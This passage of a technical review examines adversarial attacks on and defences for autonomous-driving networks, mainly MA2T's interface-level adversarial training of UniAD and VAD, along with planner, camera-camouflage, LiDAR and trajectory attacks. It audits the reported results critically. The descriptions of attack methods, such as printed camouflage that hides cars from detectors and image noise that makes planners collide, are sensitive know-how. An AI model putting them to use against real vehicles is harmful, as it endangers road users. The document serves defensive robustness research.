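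A fixed noise budget at an internal point also leaves a loophole that image-level training doesn't have, because training can change the scale of the network's features but not the scale of the camera's pixels. Suppose one module outputs the value 1 and the next multiplies it by 3. Noise of 0.1 changes the result by 0.3. If training doubles the first module's output to 2 and halves the multiplier to 1.5, the clean result is still 3, but the same noise changes it by only 0.15. The network then appears twice as robust without having learned anything about driving. An attacker limited to noise of 0.1 would do less damage, but one whose budget grew with the features would do as much as before. Normalisation layers, which hold features to a standard scale, can partly close the loophole. Comparing the size of the features before and after training would show whether this happened in UniAD's adversarial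 training.

### Reweighting the five losses

Module losses fall at different speeds. If the mapping loss drops quickly while the planning loss stalls, a fixed sum can spend much of the training on a module that needs little help. MA2T adapts a remedy called Dynamic Weight Average, from *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (2018). For K tasks, it compares each task's latest average loss with the one before and sets the weights to

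$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{\rho_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/T}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \rho_k=\frac{L_k^{\text{new}}}{L_k^{\text{old}}}$$

A task whose loss has barely fallen has a ratio near 1 and gets more weight than a task whose loss has dropped sharply. The temperature T evens out the weights, which add up to K. *M2H* (2025), a perception network with four tasks, uses the same formula with T = 2.

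Zhang and colleagues make the weights more sensitive. They standardise the ratios, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, before taking exponentials. They also accumulate the weights over time, with a rate of r = 0.2. With the accumulation read as a running average, the calculation for UniAD's five modules is

$$z_m=\frac{\rho_m-\bar\rho}{\sigma_\rho},\qquad v_m=\frac{5\,e^{z_m}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad w_m\leftarrow(1-r)\,w_m+r\,v_m$$

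so that each new weight is 80% old weight and 20% fresh estimate. The next table works through one update with invented loss ratios, starting from equal weights of 1. The planning loss has risen by 2% since the last update, and the occupancy loss has fallen by 6%.

| Module | ρ (new loss ÷ old) | z | v | New weight w | New weight if ρ is inverted | Dynamic Weight Average, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
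| Tracking | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Mapping | 0.96 | −0.71 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Motion | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Occupancy | 0.94 | −1.41 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| Planning | 1.02 | 1.41 | 2.61 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The MA2T paper's equation for the loss ratio is the inverse of the one in its algorithm listing. With the new loss in the numerator, as in Dynamic Weight Average, planning gets the most weight because it is falling behind. Putting the old loss there instead gives planning the least weight and occupancy, which is already improving fastest, the most. Either policy is defensible, but anyone who rebuilds MA2T from the paper has to pick one.

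The other problem is that Zhang and colleagues report weights between 0.981 and 1.023, a much narrower range than the formula seems to allow. The standardised ratios have a standard deviation of 1 by construction, so they can't all be close together. With five modules, the highest and lowest z must differ by at least 1.8 whatever the losses are, so the largest v is at least six times the smallest. After the first update from equal weights, the largest and smallest w would then be at least 0.2 apart, but the reported weights differ by at most 0.042.

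One possible innocent explanation is that the reported weights are averages over many updates, with different modules weighted most heavily in different updates. Another is that the code skips the standardisation. In the last column of the table, the original formula with T = 2 gives weights from 0.98 to 1.02 for the same ratios, almost exactly the reported range. The ratios are invented, so this doesn't establish what the actual code does, but it shows that ordinary changes in the losses would produce such weights without standardisation.

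If the weights stayed that close to 1, the adaptive part of MA2T can't have had much effect, because a weight of 1.02 changes a module's contribution to the loss by only 2%. The paper's test of the reweighting is inconclusive. It compares planning errors of 1.23 m and 1.31 m, a difference of 0.08 m, but the main results give 1.72 m where one would expect a matching figure. That discrepancy of at least 0.41 m makes the 0.08 m effect hard to trust. The noise is a safer explanation than the weights for whatever MA2T achieves.

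### Which design choices mattered

Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise, its target and the parts of the network that could learn. The best noise size was in the middle of the range they tried. This is unsurprising, because very small noise gives the network little to adapt to and very large noise can obscure the information that the next module needs. The best size probably has to be found again for each network, as in the language-model sweeps.

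Training with noise at all five points worked best, and the handover from tracking to motion mattered most. A plausible reason is that UniAD passes the ego-vehicle query through this handover along with the queries for other road users, so noise there can disturb both the traffic forecast and the vector from which the planner computes the car's path. Other architectures could have their weak point elsewhere, so the finding about this handover may not hold for modular driving in general.

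Training with noise computed from the total loss worked better than training with noise computed from each module's own loss or from the planning loss alone. In the same paper's attack tests, however, noise computed from the planning loss alone did the most damage to the plan, so the most damaging noise was not the best to train with.

One possible reason is that planning-only noise does not train the tracker and mapper on inputs that disrupt their own tasks, so their outputs stay fragile. Per-module noise has the opposite weakness, because it can ruin a map without changing the planned path. Whatever the reason, a model hardened with total-loss noise has not trained against the strongest known attack on its plan, so a fair test has to also include planning-only noise.

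In the last comparison, they froze some modules during the hardening and let the others learn. Freezing the late modules hurt most. This follows from where the noise enters, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Liu and colleagues that the early layers of a classifier are more important. When noise enters at the planner's input, the earlier modules have already run, so only the planner can learn to tolerate it. The planner also receives whatever remains of the noise from every earlier point, so a frozen planner is exposed to all five perturbations and cannot adapt. If the tracker is frozen instead, several later modules can still learn to compensate.

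If only the camera images carried noise, early modules could stop much of it before it spread, and the ranking of modules might well change. MA2T's evidence that the late modules matter most therefore doesn't justify neglecting the early ones when an attacker can alter only the scene.

### Newer planners and the lack of a direct successor

The public record of the MA2T paper lists only the version of 11 September 2024, so the inverted ratio and the mismatched figures have not been corrected there. No later work seems to have trained another driving network with noise at every interface. Doubts about the threat may be part of the reason, since an attacker would need white-box access to use this kind of noise.

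UniAD computes one path directly, but many newer planners score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the best. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these newer planners. One is DiffusionDrive, which starts from a small set of typical paths and refines them with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The other three are versions of GTRS, which choose from libraries of 4,096 to 16,384 paths. In all four, one or more learned scoring heads rate each candidate using the bird's-eye-view features, and no separate geometric safety check follows.

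Small noise can have a large effect in such a design. Suppose a safe path scores 2.00 and a path into the next lane scores 1.95. If noise lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, the car switches to the path into the next lane. In a planner that computes its path directly, similar noise might have shifted the path by a few centimetres.

Bouzidi and colleagues changed only the front camera image, by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, using 20 PGD steps. The planners' combined NAVSIM scores fell by 40% to 80%, and their plans caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. The attack doesn't need the correct answer, so it avoids one of the practical obstacles to the module-wise attack on UniAD. It pushes the plan directly towards reckless acceleration, the edge of the road or sudden braking. Computing the noise still took one to two seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is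 far too slow to generate a new attack for every frame while a car is moving.

Their attack also did more damage than PGD on the planner's training loss, under the same budget. This suggests a possible weakness in MA2T, which computes its noise from training losses. A network could learn to resist noise that raises its losses but remain vulnerable to noise designed to cause a crash. Bouzidi and colleagues tested planners with scoring heads and altered only images, so we don't know whether UniAD has the same weakness, but checking would take little effort.

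MA2T's procedure could carry over to these planners without much difficulty. The obvious injection point is the set of bird's-eye-view features that the scoring heads read. Picking the highest score blocks gradients, but an attack or a training loop can replace it with a weighted average of the candidates:

$$\hat\tau=\sum_v \frac{e^{\beta\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\beta\ell_u}}\,\tau_v$$

where τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and a large β makes the average follow the best candidate closely. Bouzidi and colleagues use this replacement to attack the planners, and the same gradients would serve to train them. They call for defences designed with the scoring head in mind.

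*NutVLM* (2026) presents a defence framework for vision-language driving models, which build on networks trained on images and text. The methods most similar to MA2T, though, were developed for robot arms. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested several of them under 17 kinds of disturbance and found that errors in the actions did the most harm. Its training method computes worst-case noise for the actions and requires the model to act consistently when the inputs vary in ways that don't change the task.

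MA2T applies all its noise at once, whereas *RobustVLA* treats the choice of disturbance as a bandit problem, favoring the disturbance that has done the most damage so far while still sampling the others. In simulated manipulation tasks, the method improved on its baselines by 12.6 percentage points with one underlying model and 10.4 with another. A driving developer could use the same idea to find which interface needs the most training noise, though this would require extra evaluation during training. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains only the visual encoder, which reduced failure rates by 19.1% and 36.0% under two patch attacks designed by other researchers.

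MA2T trains on recorded data, so its training doesn't include the consequences of the network's own mistakes. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) avoids this by training a driving agent through interaction with an environment, while a second agent learns to perturb its observations. The adversary plans towards a chosen harmful outcome and adapts as the driver improves, which is meant to stop the driver from memorising one style of attack. A further constraint keeps the driver's actions similar with and without the noise. However, the method adds noise only to the observations, not at the interfaces inside a modular network.

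## What interface training achieved on two driving models

Zhang and colleagues tested MA2T mainly on recorded nuScenes drives. They hardened each network five times, ran six white-box attacks with five random restarts each, and averaged the planning L2 errors. Three of the attacks use PGD with limits in different norms, and a fourth is FGSM. MI-FGSM repeats the FGSM step with momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones. AutoAttack is a widely used package of attacks designed for image classifiers, and the MA2T paper does not explain how it was adapted to a planner that outputs a path.

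All six attacks seem to alter only the camera images, since their budgets are based on the size of a nuScenes image and the researchers tested noise at the interfaces separately. For comparison, they also trained copies of both networks on altered images, which is the conventional form of adversarial training. They tried four versions of this training, one with FGSM noise and three with PGD noise in different norms. The table gives planning errors in metres and uses the ℓ∞ version to represent conventional training.

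| Attack | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, conventional | UniAD, MA2T | VAD, undefended | VAD, conventional | VAD, MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
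| PGD, ℓ∞ | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

### A clear gain on UniAD

MA2T cut UniAD's error by 0.71 m under PGD-ℓ∞ and by 0.77 m under AutoAttack, about 30% in each case, but barely changed it under ℓ1 noise. All four versions of conventional training did better than MA2T against FGSM, with errors of 1.30 to 1.47 m, so the paper's claim that MA2T consistently outperforms other methods is wrong for that attack.

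The defence also increased UniAD's planning error by 0.20 m when there was no attack. Conventional training increased it more, to between 1.38 and 1.46 m. Judged by average error alone, the hardened UniAD would be the better choice only if attacks affected more than about a fifth of its driving.

Training on altered images alone reduced the error under PGD-ℓ∞ by 0.43 m. When Zhang and colleagues ran MA2T with noise only at the four internal points, the error was 2.17 m, a reduction of 0.26 m. The full method reduced the error by 0.71 m, almost exactly the sum of the two. Interface noise therefore seems to help even when the attacker alters only the images, presumably because altered images produce altered features, which the later modules have learned to tolerate. These results separate the effects of image and interface noise only roughly, since the paper gives no noise budget for conventional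 training.

The same runs with different noise sizes weaken the finding that the handover from tracking to motion prediction matters most, which came from a test that removed or kept one type of noise at a time. In the runs with different noise sizes, setting the image noise to zero did the most harm (2.17 m), followed by the noise at the planner's input (2.13 m) and the noise between tracking and motion prediction (2.11 m). These differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

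The test behind the original finding is also puzzling, because the paper reports 20 repeats of each of its eleven settings. At three epochs per run and a day per epoch, that would take 660 days on the eight processors the paper mentions. The repeats were presumably shorter runs or repeats of the attack alone.

The benefit depended heavily on training time. After two epochs, the error under PGD-ℓ∞ was 2.07 m, no better than with conventional training. A third epoch lowered it to 1.72 m, and two more lowered it by only another 0.04 m.

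### Almost none on VAD

On VAD, MA2T lowered the error under attack by 0.02 to 0.11 m. Zhang and colleagues claim a reduction of 0.58 m, but nothing in their table of white-box results supports this figure. The largest gap between MA2T and any conventionally trained VAD is 0.44 m. They also claim a reduction of 0.64 m for UniAD, but this equals the gap between MA2T and the average of the four conventional versions under AutoAttack, not a gain over the undefended network.

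VAD's gain was probably small because its training added noise only to the internal vectors for detection, mapping, motion and planning, while the tests altered the images. UniAD's training also included image noise, and leaving that out reduced its gain by well over half.

Conventionally hardened VAD had a larger error than undefended VAD in 23 of the 24 combinations of training version and attack, so a defence could beat these hardened baselines without being very effective. The baselines' errors changed little under attack, but the same would be true of a planner that had learned to make less use of its cameras.

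The MA2T version's clean error of 1.08 m is hard to believe because it is higher than the same network's error under FGSM (0.94 m) or PGD-ℓ∞ (0.89 m). The attacks maximise the total loss of all modules, not the planning error, so they can accidentally improve the plan while making the map or the detections worse. That might explain a modest improvement, but the black-box results show a larger one.

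In those tests, the researchers computed noise on one network and applied it to the images of another. The VAD trained with MA2T had an error of 0.73 m under noise from an undefended VAD and 0.72 m under noise from an undefended UniAD, both about a third below its reported clean error of 1.08 m. The same two kinds of noise changed the errors of the conventionally hardened VADs by at most 0.01 m from their clean values. If MA2T's VAD followed that pattern, its true clean error would be about 0.72 m, nearly the same as without a defence. The undefended UniAD also has a clean error of 1.08 m, so the figure reported for MA2T's VAD may be a copying mistake.

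The attack computes its noise from the correct answer, which is the path the human driver took, so the noise contains some information about that path. A network trained on thousands of such examples could learn to read the path from the noise and would then plan better with the noise than without it. Computing the noise from the network's own undisturbed output would remove the information about the human's path.

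Whether MA2T was worth applying to VAD depends on which explanation is right. If the clean error is 1.08 m, MA2T raised it by almost half while reducing the error under attack by at most 0.11 m, and VAD would be better off without it unless most of its driving were under attack. If the figure is a mistake, the defence did VAD no harm and helped a little. One evaluation run of the hardened model would settle the matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the guidelines that Zhang and colleagues cite for their tests, urges researchers to release trained models as well as code, which would make such checks possible.

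### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack can fail because no harmful noise exists within the budget, or because such noise exists but the attack did not find it. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient gives no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a planner multiplies its input by 3 to get a sideways position in metres, and the interface that feeds it rounds every value to the nearest tenth. An input of 1.04 becomes 1.0, and the planner outputs 3.0 m. After a tiny change, the input still rounds to 1.0, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to find harmful noise. Such noise still exists, because adding 0.1 to the input gives 1.14, which rounds to 1.1 and moves the output to 3.3 m.

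An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when running the network forward but ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then 3, which immediately reveals the harmful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this and similar tricks and tested them on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

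The guidelines treat adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, as the most important part of any evaluation. Researchers who try such attacks on their own defences often do it badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test.

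Athalye and colleagues judged that ordinary PGD training on images doesn't mask gradients, and their attacks did not invalidate its claims. This counts in favour of MA2T, which extends the same procedure. But according to the guidelines, a weak form of adversarial training can produce a network that defeats the training attack by making its gradients misleading. Testing with the same attack would then overstate the network's robustness. MA2T trains with five-step PGD, and most of its tests use five-step attacks.

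Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds harmful noise where gradient-based attacks find none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to ruin the model's output completely.
- A larger budget does not lead to more damage.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can avoid all five and still mask its gradients.

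### How strong were the attacks?

The hardened UniAD shows neither of the first two signs. PGD-ℓ∞ did more damage than FGSM, and noise transferred from other networks produced errors of 1.61 to 1.69 m, below the 1.78 m from the strongest white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues report no results that test for the other three signs. Plotting planning error against the attacker's budget would test for two of them.

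VAD shows both signs. FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD-ℓ∞. The strongest transferred noise, which came from conventionally hardened networks, raised the error of the MA2T-trained VAD to 1.23 m, higher than under five of the six white-box attacks. The undefended VAD did slightly better under the same noise, with an error of 1.21 m.

But the undefended VAD shows both signs too, so MA2T probably didn't cause them. The white-box attacks were more likely too weak for this network, and one reason could be their step size. In the tests for which the paper reports it, each of the five PGD steps is a fifth of the budget, so each entry of the noise can move by at most ε. If a random start puts an entry at −0.5ε and the most harmful value is +ε, five steps in the right direction bring it only to +0.5ε. For a network that responds linearly, with starts spread evenly over the budget, such an attack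 does on average 75% of the possible damage, while FGSM does all of it by taking one step of size ε from the clean input.

Random restarts help little because, with millions of entries, every random start is about equally bad. The step-size formula in Wang and colleagues' attack avoids the problem. With five steps, it would make each step about 0.45ε, which together is enough to cross the whole perturbation budget.

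The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results raise the same doubt. A nuScenes image has 1,600 × 900 = 1.44 million pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.2, the ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ1 norm of 288,000 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 × 1,200 = 240. Zhang and colleagues list the reverse, 240 for ℓ1 and 288,000 for ℓ2. If this is only a mistake in the text, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers could have used the same noise that raised undefended UniAD's error to 2.43 m, yet their attacks produced errors of only 1.56 m and 1.62 m.

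This reasoning counts one value per pixel. With three colour values per pixel, the ℓ1 attacker would have to shrink that noise to a third of its size and the ℓ2 attacker to 58%, but the gap still suggests that both searches missed noise that would have done much more harm. If the experiments really used an ℓ1 budget of 240, the attacker could change each pixel by less than 0.0002 on average, which is hardly an attack. Either way, we can learn little about MA2T from the missing gain under ℓ1 noise. Some weakness against ℓ1 noise would be unsurprising, since Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ noise gives limited protection under other norms.

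The easiest improvement would be to run the attack for more steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, running each attack until it stopped improving. The guidelines suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't get any stronger. Running UniAD forward and backward 100 times per frame takes a lot of compute, but a few hundred frames would be enough to check whether the 1.72 m figure holds with more steps.

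*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a direct test of the attack. The tester modifies a classifier so that harmful noise is certain to exist within the budget, then runs the attack. If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support any claim about the defence. A driving version could plant a feature change known to send the car off the road and check whether five steps of PGD can find it.

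### Noise at the interfaces themselves

Three further attacks add noise to the input of every module, so they come closest to the threat MA2T was designed for. Zhang and colleagues aimed them at the three targets compared earlier: the total loss, the loss of the nearest module and the planning loss. The noise budget at each point is 0.2, twice the internal noise used in training.

The largest gain in the paper came from MA2T on UniAD against the planning-targeted attack, the most damaging of the three. MA2T reduced the error by 3.49 m, or 58%, even though its training noise did not use that target. These figures imply that the error fell from about 6.0 m to about 2.5 m, which is still slightly more than the error that PGD-ℓ∞ on the images causes in a UniAD with no defence.

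VAD's largest gain was 0.54 m, against the total-loss attack. This was five times the largest gain against altered images, which is consistent with hardening the network only at its internal points. Both networks gained least against the attack that used each module's own loss, but that attack also did the least damage, so there was less to recover.

The paper presents all three as adaptive attacks, but the total-loss attack just repeats, at test time, the search for noise used in training. The planning-targeted attack is more informative because it has a different goal. Neither exploits a specific weakness of the defence. An attacker could, for instance, scale the noise to the size of the hardened network's features, in case training had enlarged them, or try to cause a collision directly, as Bouzidi and colleagues did with newer planners.

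MA2T also reduced the average planning error by 0.15 m when there was no attack but the images were degraded by snow, frost, spatter, altered contrast or one of two kinds of random sensor noise. For most cars, these conditions are more relevant than any of the attacks, though the gain is small and was measured in an open-loop test.

### Driving in the simulator

Zhang and colleagues also let both networks drive in CARLA. They used images from the simulator to compute a single noise pattern and added it to every camera image. An attacker could prepare such a pattern in advance instead of computing new noise for each frame. They added no noise at the interfaces. The last four columns give success rates for particular driving tasks.

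| Model and condition | Driving score | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, undefended, clean | 39.42 | 4.11% | 12.50% | 14.54% | 18.54% |
| UniAD, undefended, attacked | 37.91 | 1.25% | 6.67% | 7.27% | 17.64% |
| UniAD, MA2T, attacked | 38.86 | 3.33% | 10.32% | 27.41% | 27.41% |
| VAD, undefended, clean | 37.72 | 12.50% | 17.50% | 14.54% | 25.55% |
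| VAD, undefended, attacked | 25.64 | 5.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 20.00% |
| VAD, MA2T, attacked | 35.39 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 22.68% |

The attack lowered UniAD's score by 1.51 points, and the defence raised it by 0.95. Both changes are well within the five-point spread between repeated runs, so they could be chance. VAD's score fell by 12 points, which is too much to explain this way. According to the table, MA2T recovered about four-fifths of that loss. The text, however, gives the hardened VAD's score as 26.87, which would mean it recovered only a tenth. The success rates in the table agree better with the higher score, because VAD's overtaking and emergency braking recover from zero to nearly their clean levels.

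Some of the other entries look doubtful. The hardened UniAD has identical rates for emergency braking and traffic signs, and under attack it brakes successfully almost twice as often as the undefended UniAD does on clean images. VAD's clean driving score of 37.72 also exactly matches the score that Wang, Jiang and colleagues list for UniAD. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree this closely because scores vary by several points from run to run. Someone may have copied a published score and put it under the wrong model. If so, the clean and attacked scores might come from different routes, which would make the 12-point fall less certain.

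The table also has no clean score for either hardened network. If the hardened VAD scores 36 on clean images, the noise hardly affects it and the defence does little harm to its clean performance. If it scores 45, adversarial training has improved its driving in general but left it vulnerable to the noise. The open-loop results can't show which is true, because VAD's clean L2 error is in doubt and L2 error is a poor guide to driving.

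Both networks were weak drivers to begin with. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and 86.97 for the best system in its comparison. The CARLA test used Bench2Drive's software to connect both networks to the simulator.

A better planning method can close much of that gap without replacing the underlying networks. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds learned scores for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs, and reaches 74.29 with UniAD and 75.04 with VAD. These stronger versions would give MA2T a much harder test, because an attack can't make driving much worse when the car merges successfully in 4% of attempts.

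## Hardening one module at a time

MA2T computes its noise from gradients that run from the planning loss back to the camera images, so it needs one connected network. Gradients usually can't pass between modules that come from separate teams and exchange boxes and paths, but developers can still harden each module separately by adding noise to its input and running ordinary adversarial training on its own loss.

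Hardening one module at a time takes less computation and is easier to organise than hardening the whole pipeline at once. A motion predictor can train on recorded tracks without processing images, and each team can work on its own module.

The method assumes that the budget ε covers the errors the upstream module makes. If a tracker misplaces cars by up to 0.4 m, training the predictor with a budget of 0.5 m covers those errors. If fog raises them to 1.5 m, they exceed the budget and the predictor may not handle them. If the tracker loses a car, no budget in metres applies, because there is no position to shift. Setting a very large budget can also cause problems, since the module then trains on inputs it will never receive and may get worse at ordinary ones.

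The pattern of the errors over time also matters. A tracker that places a van too far left often does so for several frames in a row, while computed noise may push the van left in one frame and right in the next.

### Camera detectors

Perception has no module before it, so its budget has to describe what an attacker can do to the scene or to the sensor readings. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, computed a paint pattern to hide a car from a detector. Using one Audi model in CARLA, they adjusted the pattern until the detector's bird's-eye-view features with the car present resembled those of the same scene without it. When they printed the pattern and stuck it on a real Audi, the detector BEVFormer missed the car in 49.6% of the cases in which it had found the normally painted one.

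For the defence, they retrained the detectors on 500 new rendered samples of the camouflaged car, with camera configurations that differed from those in the test set. The scores, all from the simulator, are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
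|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| BEVFormer-base, with segmentation | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| BEVFormer-small, with segmentation | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |

The near-complete recovery of BEVFormer-base overstates its robustness, because the training and test images show the same pattern. A detector can pass this test by learning that a car-sized block of that particular pattern is a car. The comparison doesn't include a new pattern computed against the retrained detector, which is the obvious next step for an attacker. It also doesn't include the retrained detector's score on normally painted cars.

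Another reason for doubt is that retraining may have helped simply by giving the networks more simulated samples, whatever colour the cars were. The networks were built for real images and had adapted to the simulator on only 500 samples before retraining added another 500. Lift-Splat-Shoot, a network that marks the areas of ground occupied by vehicles, scored 0.614 on camouflaged cars after retraining, compared with 0.509 on normally painted cars before, so retraining evidently did more than undo the attack. Retraining a copy on 500 ordinary samples would have separated the effect of more data from that of the camouflage.

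When Lyu and colleagues computed the attack pattern from the whole grid of bird's-eye-view features, BEVFormer-base still scored 0.612. The score fell to 0.191 only when they concentrated on the region around the car, which occupies about 3% of the grid. So for hardening a module that reads these features, noise concentrated around single objects probably imitates this threat better than noise spread evenly over the grid.

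An attacker can also alter the scene around the cars. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) left the cars unchanged and placed a specially designed object in their surroundings. The object degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors from various angles and distances. Training a detector on camouflaged cars does not expose it to such objects.

### LiDAR detectors

A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. An attacker can add, remove or move points, and a limit on how far they can be moved is easy to interpret because it is a distance in centimetres.

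*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) trained the PDV detector on the KITTI driving dataset against PGD noise that moves points by up to 10 cm. Its preferred method trains on clean and attacked scans together and adjusts the weight of each part of the loss during training. This method reached a mean average precision of 74.34% on clean scans and 76.61% on attacked ones. Simply adding the clean and attacked losses scored 0.75 points lower on clean scans and 4.13 points lower on attacked ones.

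Oddly, the detector did better under attack. The differences reported for conventional adversarial training imply an even odder result, with scores of roughly 72% on clean scans and more than 85% on attacked ones. The explanation suggested earlier for VAD would fit here too. Noise computed from the true boxes may reveal where the boxes are, in which case the attacked score would be a poor measure of robustness.

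Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, add two things to adversarial training. One is a penalty on the mutual information between the noise and the detector's output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the output carries no trace of the noise, the noise can't have changed it. They derive a bound for this:

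$$\text{average rise in error probability}\ \le\ \sqrt{I(\text{noise};\text{output})/2}$$

If the mutual information is 0.02, for example, the noise could raise the error probability by at most 0.1 on average. But the bound applies to the true mutual information, and the method has only a neural network's estimate of it. The method also adds a curriculum, in which a small network sets how quickly training moves from easy cases to hard ones. Without the curriculum, the penalty conflicted with ordinary learning and the model lost what it had already learned.

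The table gives their average precision for cars on KITTI, in percent. The attack is IFGM, an iterated form of FGSM.

| Training | PointPillars, clean | PointPillars, attacked | TED, clean | TED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.31 | 51.71 | 87.91 | 76.14 |
| Adversarial training | 79.02 | 59.53 | 88.00 | 78.38 |
| With the information penalty | 79.12 | 64.50 | 88.21 | 82.86 |
| With the penalty and curriculum | 78.78 | 76.96 | 88.29 | 87.15 |

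Adversarial training alone recovered less than a third of the performance PointPillars lost to the attack. The full method, which adds other components to adversarial training, recovered nearly all of it without reducing performance on clean inputs.

However, Darabi and colleagues tested the detectors against only four attacks, and PGD was not one of them. In the same paper's tests on classifying single objects, PGD was far more damaging than IFGM. The accuracy of an undefended PointTransformer fell from 93.8% to 89.6% under IFGM and to 27.9% under PGD. Darabi and colleagues also explain that their penalty makes the network's gradients less sensitive to noise. That may be real robustness, but masked gradients could also look this way. Their defended classifiers did hold up well against PGD (89.1% for PointTransformer), which is encouraging, but the detectors should be tested against it too.

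*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found recent detectors as vulnerable as their predecessors. High-capacity detectors that divide space into small cubes were more vulnerable to shifted points than those that divide it into vertical columns. A developer who changes the architecture therefore can't assume that the old budget and training recipe still work.

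Retraining on attacked data also helped the localization module, which estimates the car's position. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack that hides regions of the LiDAR scan from this module. After training with 1,000 attacked samples, the module performed almost as well as it had before the attack. As with the camouflage, it was tested against the same attack used in training.

### RobustTraj: noise on past trajectories

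A motion predictor forecasts where each road user will go from its past positions. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider another driver who follows a slightly unusual path to mislead the predictor. They model this as noise that moves the recorded positions by at most ε, either 0.5 m or 1 m, in the ℓ∞ norm. They chose 1 m as the most a standard car can deviate without entering another lane. The same noise can also represent a tracker's error in locating the car, so the method covers both external attacks and upstream errors.

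Plain adversarial training worked badly here because the predictors are random. AgentFormer, the main test model, combines a random code with the past positions to produce one possible future, and repeats this to get several candidates. Each draw gives a different gradient, so the search for harmful noise keeps changing direction. The RobustTraj method computes the noise with the average code instead of a random one, which gives the attack a stable gradient.

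The predictor may also learn to ignore its input. Cao and colleagues showed this by training a similar random model to complete images of handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. When they added adversarial noise to that quarter, the model stopped using the quarter and drew the same digit whatever it showed. A motion predictor that did this would forecast typical traffic, largely regardless of what the actual cars were doing.

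To prevent this, RobustTraj also trains on clean data and penalises any change that the noise causes in the encoded history f(X):

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}(X+\delta,Y)+L_{\text{pred}}(X,Y)+0.1\,\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|_2$$

Here X is the set of past trajectories and Y is the true future. Finally, the researchers add synthetic trajectories to the training set. A simple model of how a car steers and accelerates keeps these drivable, and a penalty pushes them away from other road users.

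They added the components one at a time to a smaller version of AgentFormer. The errors are average displacement errors in metres for the best of five forecasts on nuScenes.

| Training, with ε = 0.5 m | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 |
| Noise from the average code | 2.61 | 3.88 |
| With the penalty on encoded changes | 2.29 | 3.76 |
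| With clean data as well | 2.23 | 3.71 |
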